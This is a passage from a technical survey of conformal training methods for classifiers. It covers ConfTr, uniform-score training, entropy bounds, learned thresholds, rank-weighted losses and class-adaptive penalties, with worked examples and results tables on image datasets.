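A model with very few parameters can be trained by search instead of gradients. In *Training conformal predictors*, Colombo and Vovk (2020) trained a one-parameter classifier to distinguish two handwritten digits. They tried a fine grid of values and kept the one with the lowest "observed fuzziness", the sum of the p-values of the wrong labels. Low p-values for wrong labels mean small sets at any error level. This method gave better conformal predictors than choosing the parameter by prediction error. Such a search is not possible over the millions of weights in a neural network.

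For regression, Bellotti's *Constructing normalized nonconformity measures based on maximizing predictive efficiency* (2020) replaced the exact optimization problem with a differentiable approximation and used gradient descent. This produced narrower intervals on several datasets. The best parameter values usually differed between confidence levels, which suggests that a model trained for one error level may not be the best for another.

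Bellotti (2021), in *Optimized conformal classification using gradient descent approximation*, applied the same approach to classification. During training, a label belongs to the set if its logit is above 1. A smooth curve replaces the hard yes or no, so each label has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The loss is roughly

(average membership of the correct label − (1 − α))² + λ · (average soft set size)

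where the soft set size is the sum of the memberships and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms are necessary. In the lesion example from the first section, the logits were 3.0 for melanoma, 2.6 for the mole and at most 0.8 for the rest, so the set is {melanoma, mole}. Subtracting 1.8 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but cuts the set to melanoma alone. With the size term by itself, training could push all the logits down until every set was empty. The coverage term prevents this by penalising batches in which too few correct labels, or too many, are in their sets.

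After training, Bellotti computes a new threshold with an ordinary split conformal predictor, which restores the guarantee. The method reduced set sizes on most of the datasets in the original study, which used only linear models. Stutz and colleagues later tested it on harder tasks at a 99% target, with both a cut-off on the logits and LAC:

| Dataset | Logit cut-off, ordinary training | Logit cut-off, Bellotti | LAC, ordinary training | LAC, Bellotti |
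|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.23 | 2.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.52 | 1.83 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 5.07 | 3.95 | 2.66 | 3.48 |

Bellotti's training shrank the logit-based sets by 22% to 27%. But on the digits and letters, an ordinary network with LAC had smaller sets than Bellotti's network with either scoring rule. Changing the scoring rule, which requires no retraining, would have helped more than the training did.

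### ConfTr step by step

Stutz and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a small conformal calibration in every training step. With batches of 500 images and a 99% coverage target, a step goes as follows.

1. Split the batch at random into a calibration half and a prediction half of 250 images each, and run the network on all of them.
2. For each calibration image, take the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label.
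3. Compute the cut-off τ from these 250 numbers. The ordinary conformal rule would pick the second lowest. ConfTr uses a smooth sorting routine, which can blend that number with its neighbours when they are close together.
4. For each prediction image, give every label k a soft membership Cₖ = σ((log pₖ − τ) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). T controls the smoothing. A small T gives memberships close to 0 or 1, and a large T pulls them towards one half.
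5. Compute the size loss, max(0, Σₖ Cₖ − κ). By default κ is 1, so a set with a single label costs nothing.
6. Optionally, add a classification loss, which in its basic form is 1 − C_y, where y is the correct label. It is close to zero when the correct label is clearly in the set.
7. Average the losses over the prediction half, take the logarithm, and update the weights. The gradient passes through the memberships and also through τ.

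The logarithm makes the loss depend on relative changes, so reducing the size loss from 10 to 9 counts for as much as reducing it from 2 to 1.8.

Each training step recomputes the cut-off, so coverage on the prediction half stays at about 99%, apart from smoothing error. The size loss therefore works without a coverage term. Lowering every logit by the same amount has no effect, since it changes neither the probabilities nor the cut-off.

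Stutz and colleagues tested how much the calibration step matters by training with a fixed cut-off on the log-probabilities instead, with otherwise similar losses. LAC sets averaged 2.50 labels on MNIST and 2.69 on Fashion-MNIST, both larger than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last layer, the fixed cut-off did as well as the best version of ConfTr, with 2.84 labels. The calibration step therefore made a clear difference only when they trained the whole network.

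### A soft set worked through

The confident output used earlier to compare scoring rules had probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. At a cut-off of 0.20, the actual prediction set contains two labels. The table gives the soft memberships under two versions of the smoothing. One compares the probabilities with the cut-off, using T = 0.1, and the other compares the logarithms of both, as ConfTr does, using T = 1.

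| Probability | In the true set? | Membership from probabilities, T = 0.1 | Membership from log-probabilities, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | yes | 0.971 | 0.733 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.622 | 0.556 |
| 0.12 | no | 0.310 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| 0.03 | no | 0.154 | 0.130 |
| **Size** | **2** | **2.24** | **1.99** |

For the second label, the probability version gives σ((0.25 − 0.20) / 0.1) = σ(0.5), or 0.62. The soft size is 2.24, and the true size is 2. With κ = 1, the size loss is 1.24, where an exact count would give 1. If the second label is the correct one, the classification loss is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38.

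Unlike the exact count, the soft size responds to small changes. Lowering the second label's probability by 0.01 reduces the soft size by about 0.024, while the same change to the top label reduces it by only 0.003, because the top label is well inside the set. Training therefore mainly affects the probabilities of labels near the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.21 reduces the soft size by about 0.076, because it lowers all five memberships.

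The size loss does not depend on which label is correct. It would be 1.24 whether the correct label were the 0.55 one or the 0.03 one. Without the classification loss, the correct labels affect training only through the cut-off, mainly through the few calibration images on which the network gives the correct label its lowest probabilities. Raising those probabilities raises the cut-off and shrinks the sets of every image in the prediction half. This is how ConfTr trains a network to be less wrong on its worst cases, and why noise in the cut-off's gradient matters so much.

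With T = 1, the log-probability version simplifies to p / (p + cut-off). Its close match to the true size in the table is luck, because the memberships that are too low happen to offset those that are too high. The log-probability version works better than the probability version when there are many classes. In the probability version, a label with a probability of almost zero still has a membership of σ(−2), or 0.12. Ninety-five such labels would add about 11 to the soft size, so most of the loss would come from labels far below the cut-off. In the log-probability version, a label with probability 0.0001 adds only 0.0005.

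Stutz and colleagues give another reason for using logarithms. When a probability is close to zero, a large change in the logit barely moves it, so little gradient reaches the weights, whereas the log-probability still changes. The logarithm also preserves the order of the labels, so the exact sets are the same with or without it and only the training signal differs. Training directly on APS scores was unstable. On MNIST, ten networks trained that way produced sets averaging 5.79 labels with a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 2.18 and 0.025 for ConfTr on log-probabilities.

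### Why the guarantee survives

The thresholds computed during training have no coverage guarantee, because the smooth quantile and soft sets are approximations and the training images are reused many times. ConfTr therefore discards these thresholds, and the user calibrates the finished network on fresh labelled images with exact sorting and exact sets, using LAC, APS or any other rule. The weights are fixed by then, so the rank argument applies as it would to any other network. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025), which extends the approach to other kinds of error, also recomputes the threshold on a fresh calibration set. In the MNIST tests of ConfTr, coverage after this final calibration was between 99.0% and 99.1%.

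A poor approximation during training can make the sets larger than necessary, but it cannot lower average coverage. The error level used in training can also differ from the one used afterwards.

### What ConfTr achieved

Stutz and colleagues trained ten networks for each method, each on a random resample of the training data. They then split the held-out images randomly into calibration and test sets ten times, so each result is an average over 100 evaluations. The target coverage was always 99%. They used a linear model for the digits and small networks with two hidden layers for the clothing and letters. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained a ResNet with cross-entropy, froze it, and retrained only the last layer with ConfTr.

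| Dataset (classes) | LAC: ordinary | LAC: ConfTr | LAC: ConfTr + classification loss | APS: ordinary | APS: ConfTr | APS: ConfTr + classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.16 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 2.05 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST (52) | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
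| CIFAR-100 (100) | 10.63 | 10.78 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.99 | 12.73 |

With LAC, ConfTr helped most on the clothing pictures, where the version with a classification loss cut the average set from 2.05 labels to 1.67. The sets contain the correct label 99% of the time, so the average number of wrong labels fell by 36%, from 1.06 to 0.68. The same version reduced average set size by 3% and 2% on the two CIFAR datasets. Without the classification loss, ConfTr made no difference on the letters and slightly enlarged the CIFAR-100 sets.

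ConfTr shrinks APS sets much more, by 11% to 32%, but they are larger to begin with. On CIFAR-100, it reduced them from 16.62 labels to 12.73, which is still more than the 10.63 that LAC gives with no special training. The same is true on the letters. On these tasks, ConfTr is therefore useful mainly to someone who has chosen APS for its more even coverage. The published APS results don't show whether coverage remains as even after the training.

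Stutz and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR gains are small because the frozen features came from cross-entropy training and left the last layer little room to improve. Replacing the last layer with a network of two hidden layers didn't help, with LAC sets averaging 2.89 labels on CIFAR-10 against 2.88. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits the possibility that cross-entropy training had already produced nearly the smallest sets those networks could give. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training a whole deep network with ConfTr, which their experiments don't include.

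The tuning procedure also favours ConfTr somewhat. Stutz and colleagues searched up to 792 combinations of batch size, learning rate, T, λ and κ, and kept the one with the smallest sets on three random divisions of the calibration and test images. The images used to measure the final sizes therefore also helped choose the settings. Ordinary training has fewer settings to tune, so it could benefit less from this. The 19% improvement on Fashion-MNIST is too large for this to explain, but the 2% improvement on CIFAR-100 may not be. The ordinary networks also had no temperature scaling, which Dabah and Tirer found could shrink LAC sets at strict targets.

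Conformal training helped little on data with two classes. At 99% coverage, LAC sets for rating white wines as good or bad shrank from an average of 1.76 labels to 1.74, while accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.9%. On credit-risk records, the average set size fell from 1.86 to 1.77 when training included the classification loss and rose to 1.88 when it didn't.

Gains on the letters were larger at stricter coverage targets. Stutz and colleagues took networks trained for 99% coverage, without the classification loss, and calibrated them for stricter levels. This training reduced LAC sets from 4.10 labels to 3.37 at 99.5% coverage and from 15.73 to 13.65 at 99.9%, but made no difference at 99%.

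### Smaller sets from a less accurate network

Networks trained from scratch with ConfTr can be 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. On the letters, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.5% with the classification loss, while the LAC sets shrank by 6%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. Accuracy hardly changed on the clothing pictures or, with the frozen features, on the CIFAR datasets.

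The two measures can move in opposite directions because the size loss does not reward ranking the correct label first. In the worked example, swapping the probabilities of the top two labels would leave the soft size at 2.24. The 52 letter classes include both capitals and lower case, and a handwritten "o" is often impossible to tell from an "O". A set with 99% coverage has to contain both, whichever ranks first. Cross-entropy training still rewards getting the order right as often as possible. ConfTr does not, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy, though Stutz and colleagues did not test this.

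The loss of accuracy matters when an application shows both the top answer and the set, as a diagnostic tool might. The application could take the top answer from an ordinary network and the set from a conformally trained one, but the set would sometimes not contain that answer.

### How large the batches must be

Each training step calibrates on half a batch, and a strict coverage target needs many calibration examples. At α = 0.01, the threshold is finite only with at least 99 of them, so the batch needs at least 198 images. A batch of 100 leaves 50 for calibration, and the exact conformal rule would then include every label regardless of the network's weights. ConfTr's smooth quantile avoids this by returning a threshold near the lowest of the 50 scores, which covers the true label of a new image about 98% of the time. This threshold is still very noisy because it depends mostly on the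 one image with the lowest score.

On MNIST without the classification loss, the effect was drastic:

| Batch size | Calibration images | Cut-off under the exact rule | Average LAC set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | none (every label enters) | 7.3–9.7 labels | 11–22% |
| 500 | 250 | 2nd-lowest score | 2.17–2.18 | about 90% |

The ranges cover three learning rates. With ten classes, 11% accuracy is hardly better than guessing, so training had failed. Stutz and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the small number of calibration examples.

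However, the limit of 198 is not a reliable guide to when training fails. Batches of 100 worked best for the letters, the clothing pictures and the last layer on CIFAR-100, with and without the classification loss, and for MNIST when that loss was included. The classification loss gives the network a signal from every image in the prediction half, so training depends less on the cut-off, but this can't explain the cases that worked without the loss. A developer has to test whether a given batch size works.

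Training at a 99.9% target would need batches of nearly 2,000 images for an exact finite threshold, which would take a lot of memory with a large network. Stutz and colleagues avoided such large batches on the letters by training at 99% and calibrating at 99.9%.

A 90% target needs only nine calibration images, but when Stutz and colleagues trained on MNIST with α = 0.1 and left the other settings unchanged, the sets grew to 8.07 labels and accuracy fell to 12.9%. With α = 0.05, the sets had 7.23 labels and accuracy was 39.8%. They conclude that the other settings must be tuned again for lower coverage targets. Their main results are therefore all for 99% coverage, while most studies of set size use 90%.

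Results were much less sensitive to smoothing. On MNIST, values of T from 0.05 to 5 gave average sets of 2.18 to 2.23 labels, and only 0.01 and 10 were noticeably worse. Later work has found ConfTr less dependable, and Noorani and colleagues attribute its instability to the noisy gradient of the cut-off.

### Training on top of an ensemble

The earlier discussion of ensembles left open how much combining several networks could shrink the sets. Stutz and colleagues trained 18 networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 75.1% and 82.7%. At a 99% coverage target, LAC sets averaged 3.10 labels across the 18 networks and 2.84 for the best one. The researchers then trained a small network with two hidden layers on the logits of all 18.

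With cross-entropy training, the combined classifier was 85.9% accurate and its prediction sets averaged 2.40 labels. With ConfTr, the accuracy was the same and the sets averaged 2.35 labels. Combining the networks removed 0.70 labels from the average, and conformal training removed another 0.05. This suggests that better information about the image reduced set size far more than a loss that targets set size did.

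### Choosing what the sets contain

ConfTr can also influence which images get small sets and which labels appear together. Adjusting the threshold of a trained network gives much less control over either. Stutz and colleagues were motivated by medicine, where a clinic might accept larger sets for dangerous conditions in return for smaller ones for harmless conditions, so that doctors spend their time on the riskier cases.

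ConfTr can shrink the sets of one class by multiplying the size loss by 10 for images of that class. On CIFAR-10, this shrank the sets by 20% or more for many of the classes, including cats, which have larger sets than easier classes such as cars. On CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes grouped into 20 families of five, the same method could shrink the sets of a single family by more than 30%. The average set size over all classes usually rose slightly. Without such weights, ConfTr left the relative set sizes of the classes mostly unchanged. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) adjusts the size penalty for each class automatically and reports better results than ConfTr when some classes are rare.

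Controlling which labels appear together uses the full form of the classification loss:

L(y, y) · (1 − C_y) + Σₖ L(y, k) · Cₖ, where the sum runs over the wrong labels k

The user chooses the weights in the table L. Ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere give the basic version from the steps above. A positive L(coat, shirt) adds a penalty whenever the soft set for a picture of a coat contains "shirt".

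On the clothing pictures, penalising coat–shirt confusion in both directions reduced the share of all test images that were coats with "shirt" in the set, or shirts with "coat" in the set, by about one percentage point. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so this is roughly one coat in ten. As the penalty grew, "pullover" appeared more often in the sets for coats. The network's accuracy hardly changed and coverage stayed at 99%, so the ambiguity moved to another pair of labels.

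Penalties can also keep two groups of labels apart. Stutz and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 classes into 35 human-made and 65 natural ones and measured how often a set for an image from one group contained any label from the other:

| Penalty | Average set size | Human-made images with a natural label in the set | Natural images with a human-made label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.44 | 40.1% | 29.6% |
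| On natural labels for human-made images | 16.50 | 15.8% | 70.3% |
| On human-made labels for natural images | 11.35 | 45.4% | 17.6% |

The penalty on natural labels made them less common in sets for human-made images, as intended, but the share of natural images with a human-made label in the set more than doubled, and the average set grew by 58%. Stutz and colleagues call this increase slight, which is inconsistent with their own figures. The penalty on human-made labels increased the average set size by only 9%. On CIFAR-10, sets for images of other classes contained "cat" 36.5% of the time before training with a penalty and 26.4% afterwards, while the average size rose only from 2.84 labels to 2.92. An attempt to keep CIFAR-10's vehicles and animals apart achieved almost nothing. The share of vehicle images with an animal label in the set fell from 22.2% to 20.0%, but the share of animal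 images with a vehicle label rose from 16.5% to 22.7%.

Calibration guarantees average coverage but none of these effects, which depend on the network, so users have to measure them on test data. The risk is greatest in the medical uses that inspired the method. Penalizing "melanoma" in the sets of patients with harmless moles lowers the network's melanoma probability on ambiguous images, some of which show melanomas. Coverage of melanomas could then fall unless the clinic calibrates each class separately.

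## Conformal training methods since 2022

Most methods that followed ConfTr address a particular fault in it. Its size loss does not depend on which images get sets that miss the correct label, and it gives the network little information about what the correct label is. ConfTr also takes its threshold from a small batch, replaces the label count with a smooth approximation, and penalises every class equally. In their own papers, the newer methods nearly always produce smaller sets than ConfTr or cross-entropy. The reductions range from almost nothing to more than half, with the largest on a few datasets.

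### Training for uniform scores

Average coverage can be high even when coverage of hard images is poor, and a loss that rewards only small sets does not prevent this. In *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning*, Einbinder, Romano and colleagues (2022) use a loss that measures how far a network's APS scores are from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the network's probabilities were the true ones, the scores would be uniform on easy and hard images alike, so coverage would be equal too.

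The method splits the training images into two halves. It computes the cross-entropy on the first half and the APS scores of the correct labels on the second, then combines them:

loss = (1 − λ) · cross-entropy + λ · max over w of |F(w) − w|

Here F(w) is the share of scores at or below w, and uniform scores would give F(w) = w. The largest gap between F(w) and w is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. As in ConfTr, smooth sorting makes the statistic differentiable.

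Suppose a network always has a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. Its scores are spread from 0 to 0.99 when it is right and all lie above 0.99 when it is wrong. At w = 0.99, F(w) is 0.80, so the gap between F(w) and w is 0.19 and the loss penalises the overconfidence. The second half of the data affects training only through the distribution of its scores, so memorising those images does little to reduce the loss.

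An uninformative classifier can have uniform scores. One that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has uniform scores over the whole dataset, and only the cross-entropy term penalizes it. The loss measures uniformity only over all images together, but equal coverage for every input would require uniform scores at each input.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 after erasing part of 20% of the images, which made those images very hard to recognise. They had no public code for ConfTr, so they built a hybrid that combines their own algorithm with ConfTr's aim of small sets. The table shows results for 45,000 training images and a 90% target. "Stopped early" means they kept the version of the network with the best accuracy on separate validation images.

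| Loss | Training | Coverage, intact images | Coverage, damaged images | Set size, intact | Set size, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | full | 92% | 84% | 3.30 | 4.43 |
| Cross-entropy | stopped early | 92% | 81% | 1.50 | 5.05 |
| Small-set hybrid | full | 92% | 81% | 5.54 | 5.75 |
| Small-set hybrid | stopped early | 91% | 86% | 1.38 | 5.30 |
| Uniform scores | full | 90% | 90% | 1.41 | 5.95 |
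| Uniform scores | stopped early | 90% | 87% | 1.41 | 6.09 |

The fully trained cross-entropy network overfitted, with 68% accuracy on intact images compared with 81% for the network trained with the new loss. Early stopping removed most of that difference. The new loss didn't produce smaller sets than early-stopped cross-entropy, averaging about 2.3 labels per set over all images, intact and damaged, compared with about 2.2. It raised coverage of the damaged images from 81% to 87% or 90%.

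On credit-card customer records with an 80% coverage target, full training raised coverage of customers who defaulted from 51% to 60%. It also increased the average set size from 1.25 to 1.34 labels and the error rate of the top prediction from 26% to 33%. Training the CIFAR-10 network took about 20 hours, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. Einbinder and colleagues say the method seems to need a fairly large training set. Later papers call the method CUT, for conformal uncertainty-aware training.

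### Entropy and the size of the sets

The conditional entropy of the label, written H(Y|X), measures the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input:

H(Y|X) = −E[log P(Y|X)]

The conditional entropy of the label given the input is zero if the input always determines the label and log m if every input leaves m equally likely labels. It depends only on the task, as does the smallest possible set size, so training cannot change either.

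Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, connect the two quantities. Suppose a person who knows the input and its prediction set wants to find out the label. The person first learns whether the set contains it. If so, |C| candidates remain, and if not, K − |C| remain. Uncertainty among m candidates is never more than log m, so adding the steps gives

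H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C|), given a miss] + (1 − α) · E[log |C|, given a hit]

where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is the uncertainty about whether the set contains the label. (With n calibration examples, the last factor is 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).) This is a version of Fano's inequality, a classical result about errors in communication.

The inequality also limits how small the sets can be. For example, a task with 100 classes might have H(Y|X) = log 10, the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely labels. At 99% coverage, the sets that contain the correct label must then average at least about 9.2 labels, however the model is trained.

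Correia and colleagues use such upper bounds on the entropy as training losses. Because the entropy is fixed, lowering a bound brings it closer to the true value, and they hope this will also push the network's probabilities towards the true ones. Cross-entropy is also such a bound, and it equals the entropy when the network's probabilities are correct. ConfTr's size loss, the logarithm of the average set size, is another, but it is looser than the Fano bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

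The size loss and the simple Fano bound depend only on how many labels the sets contain. Two further bounds also use the network's probabilities. The model-based Fano bound replaces log |C| with the cross-entropy among the labels in the set, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. When the set misses the true label, the bound treats the labels outside the set in the same way.

The other bound is the cross-entropy minus a correction. For a large calibration set, the correction is

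(1 − α) · log((1 − α)/q) + α · log(α/(1 − q))

where q is the average total probability that the network gives to the labels in its sets. The correction is zero if q equals the true coverage and positive otherwise, so this bound is never looser than cross-entropy. With 99% coverage and q = 0.999, it is only 0.014. One way to understand it is that it removes the penalty for misjudging how often the sets contain the label, since conformal calibration corrects that error anyway. Correia and colleagues call this the DPI bound because it follows from the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

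They trained networks on CIFAR-100 from scratch, whereas Stutz and colleagues had retrained only the last layer. At a 99% target, the average set sizes were:

| Training loss | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.70 | 26.02 |
| ConfTr | 32.80 | 40.58 |
| ConfTr + classification loss | 66.48 | 32.91 |
| Simple Fano bound | 40.30 | 33.80 |
| Model-based Fano bound | 14.61 | 21.68 |
| DPI bound | 17.55 | 17.41 |

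The three losses based on soft set membership alone did worse than cross-entropy, and the two that use the probabilities did better. Correia and colleagues suggest that set size gives too weak a signal to train a large network from scratch. The differences were small on easier data such as CIFAR-10, where LAC sets averaged 1.66 labels with the model-based bound and 1.69 with cross-entropy. The repetitions vary only the division between calibration and test images, so the table doesn't show how much the results would change if the same network were retrained.

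Lowering the entropy itself had a larger effect. The 100 classes fall into 20 families, and when Correia and colleagues gave the classifier each test image's family, the average LAC set for the cross-entropy network shrank from 19.70 labels to 10.28. They added only a single linear layer and did not retrain the network.

### Learning the threshold

ConfTr recomputes its threshold from every batch, so the value jumps from step to step. Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, turn the threshold into a number that training learns along with the weights. Their method, DPSM, has two levels. The upper level minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times the soft set size at the current threshold q. The lower level keeps q at the right value by minimising the pinball loss of each correct label's score S:

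(1 − α)(S − q) if S ≥ q, and α(q − S) otherwise

The average pinball loss is lowest when a share α of the scores lies above q, as the conformal threshold requires. Each step therefore moves the threshold slightly:

q ← q + γ · (share of the batch's scores above q − α)

where γ is a learning rate. If 14% of the scores lie above q and α is 0.1, q rises by 0.04γ. Many small moves average out the noise of the individual batches.

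Shi and colleagues prove that, with batches of s images, the error in a batch-based size loss is at least of order 1/s and at most of order 1/√s. With a learned threshold, the error is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. For 50,000 images and batches of 128, the batch-based rates are 0.008 and 0.09, and the learned-threshold rate is 0.004. The advantage could therefore be twentyfold or less than twofold, and unknown constants add to the uncertainty. The theorem also assumes that the lower level is solved exactly, which the algorithm has not yet been proven to do. In a test on CIFAR-100, the learned threshold was further from the correct value than ConfTr's for the first 25 epochs (passes through the training data), but almost exact after epoch 35.

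DPSM treats q as a constant when it updates the weights. This removes the noisy threshold gradient that Noorani and colleagues blame for ConfTr's instability, but the size loss could use the correct labels only through that gradient. Without it, the size term rewards moving any label near the cut-off towards exclusion, including the correct one, so all the information about which label is right has to come from the cross-entropy term.

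Shi and colleagues report that, at a 90% coverage target, DPSM's sets were on average 20.46% smaller than those of the best competitor across three image datasets, two networks and two scores (LAC and APS). Most of this reduction comes from Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, where it averaged about 49%. It averaged about 5% across CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, LAC sets averaged 3.01 labels with CUT and 2.94 with DPSM, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs.

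### Weighting by the rank of the correct label

Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, drop the soft set altogether. They found that ConfTr's soft set size stayed far above the actual set size throughout training on CIFAR-100, which makes it a poor guide. Their loss is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by the rank r of the correct label:

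loss = r · (−log p)

where p is the probability of the correct label and training treats r as a fixed weight. In the skin-lesion example, the loss is 0.65 if the lesion is a melanoma, the top-ranked label. It is 2 × 1.05, or 2.1, if the lesion is a mole, and about 8.5 if it is a keratosis, which ranks third. The method needs no soft memberships and no threshold or error level during training.

The justification has two steps. The first is a bound on the expected set size:

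E|C(X)| ≤ E[r] + K · (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))

This holds because the labels in a set fall into two groups. At most r of them rank at or above the correct label. The rest rank below it, and because LAC and APS scores increase with rank, they can be included only if the correct label is too. The correct label is included for about 1 − α of the inputs, and each of those sets contains at most K lower-ranked labels.

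The second step bounds the rank by the loss. The r labels ranked at or above the correct one each have a probability of at least p, so r · p ≤ 1. It follows that

r − 1 ≤ r − r · p = r · (1 − p) ≤ r · (−log p)

Both steps are correct, but the first gives very little information about real set sizes. With 100 classes and a 90% target, the extra term is 90, so the bound is at least 91 labels, whereas measured sets average two or three. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be large but argue that this does not matter, because training cannot change it and can only reduce the rank.

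However, such a loose bound allows the sets to grow while the average rank falls. Suppose one network ranks the correct label first for 95% of images and 51st for the rest, which gives an average rank of 3.5. Another ranks it first for half the images and second for the other half, which gives an average of 1.5. With rank as the score and a 90% target, the first network's sets contain one label and the second's contain two. The average rank depends heavily on the worst few images, but a 90% target allows the sets to miss them.

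Jia and colleagues compared their loss with cross-entropy, CUT and ConfTr on the same three datasets as Shi and colleagues, again with a 90% coverage target. Their loss gave the smallest sets in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its sets were on average 21.38% smaller than the best competitor's. As in Shi and colleagues' results, most of this reduction came from Caltech-101, where it averaged 52% over four comparisons, compared with 6% over the other eight. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the average set size fell only from 2.07 labels to 2.04 with LAC, and it rose from 2.19 to 2.34 with APS.

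That comparison does not include DPSM, but the two papers report identical set sizes for their cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-100, so their results can be roughly compared. The rank-weighted loss gave slightly smaller LAC sets than DPSM on CIFAR-100 (2.68 labels against 2.94 for a ResNet). DPSM did better with a DenseNet on iNaturalist, at 61 labels against 67.

The rank-weighted loss also gives more weight to harder images, whereas the weights Liu and colleagues chose for adversarial training favour near misses. It multiplies the loss on an image whose correct label ranks 51st by 51, but Liu and colleagues found that stressing the hardest images enlarged the sets. They trained on attacked images, so the result may not carry over, but it leaves doubt about whether weights should keep growing with rank.

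### Exact gradients and other kinds of error

ConfTr's smooth sorting replaces the threshold with a close approximation that has a gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary, because the exact threshold already has a gradient, which is the gradient of the single calibration score it equals. Noorani and colleagues identified this gradient as noisy, so computing it exactly doesn't remove the noise.

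The larger contribution of conformal risk training is that it extends to errors other than missed labels. It builds on conformal risk control, which applies to any loss L(λ) that has a known maximum B and increases with a setting λ, where a higher λ means bolder predictions. The user picks the largest λ that satisfies

(B + Σᵢ Lᵢ(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ α

with the sum running over N calibration examples. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this reduces to the usual threshold. With 19 examples and α = 0.1, (1 + misses)/20 ≤ 0.1 allows one miss, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as in the earlier example.

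Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a network that marks polyps in colonoscopy images, training it to wrongly mark fewer healthy pixels while limiting the share of polyp pixels it missed. Applying risk control only after training met the limit but, when the limit was 1%, wrongly marked as many as 80% of the healthy pixels. Including the constraint during training also met the limit, and reduced these errors by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

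The method also covers the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the worst 5% and any fixed number t, this risk is at most t plus the average of max(0, L − t)/0.05, where L is the loss. This bound is an ordinary average, so a user can control it in the usual way. In a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity, training with the constraint raised a measure of profit by 7% to 23% compared with applying it afterwards. Fine-tuning for profit alone and adding the constraint later gave no improvement. Training with the final procedure in mind helped in these experiments, but they didn't measure the size of classification sets.

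*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) starts from a method that preserves coverage when an attacker alters the input image. The method averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image. If the attacker changes the image by at most a distance ε, the averaged score, on a suitable scale, moves by at most ε/σ, where σ is the strength of the noise, so raising the threshold by ε/σ preserves coverage under any such attack.

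An earlier version of the method ignored the error from averaging over a limited number of copies, so its guarantee did not hold in practice. Yan and colleagues add a margin for that error, but the sets then often include every label. To shrink the sets, they propose transforming the scores after training and using a robust form of conformal training. These changes reduced the average size by factors of up to 4.4 on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet. In the best cases, sets that had included every label shrank to roughly 2 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000.

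### A separate penalty for each class

ConfTr multiplies the size loss by the same weight, λ, for every class. If some classes have few training images, the common classes dominate this loss, and the sets for rare classes stay large. Giving each class its own λ would help, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so testing even five values for each would mean 5¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to search.

*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (CaCT) learns the penalties with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. The constraint is that the average soft set for each class k should hold at most one label. Let zₖ be the amount by which the class exceeds this limit. The method adds to the cross-entropy a term for each class:

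λₖ · zₖ + ½ · ρₖ · zₖ²

(If λₖ + ρₖzₖ is negative, a constant replaces this term.) After each pass through the training data, the method measures zₖ on validation images and updates the penalty:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + ρₖ · zₖ)

If two classes both have λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the penalty rises to 2.5 for one that averages three labels per set and falls to 0.4 for one that averages 0.9. When a class stays over the limit without improving, the method also multiplies its ρ by 1.2, which makes later corrections larger.

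The table shows average LAC set sizes at a 90% coverage target. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, some classes have far fewer training images than others, while the calibration and test images are unchanged.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.41 | 5.87 | 8.30 |
| ConfTr | 4.76 | 5.45 | 7.84 |
| CUT (uniform scores) | 3.00 | 5.41 | 4.84 |
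| Simple Fano bound | 4.12 | 5.01 | 4.78 |
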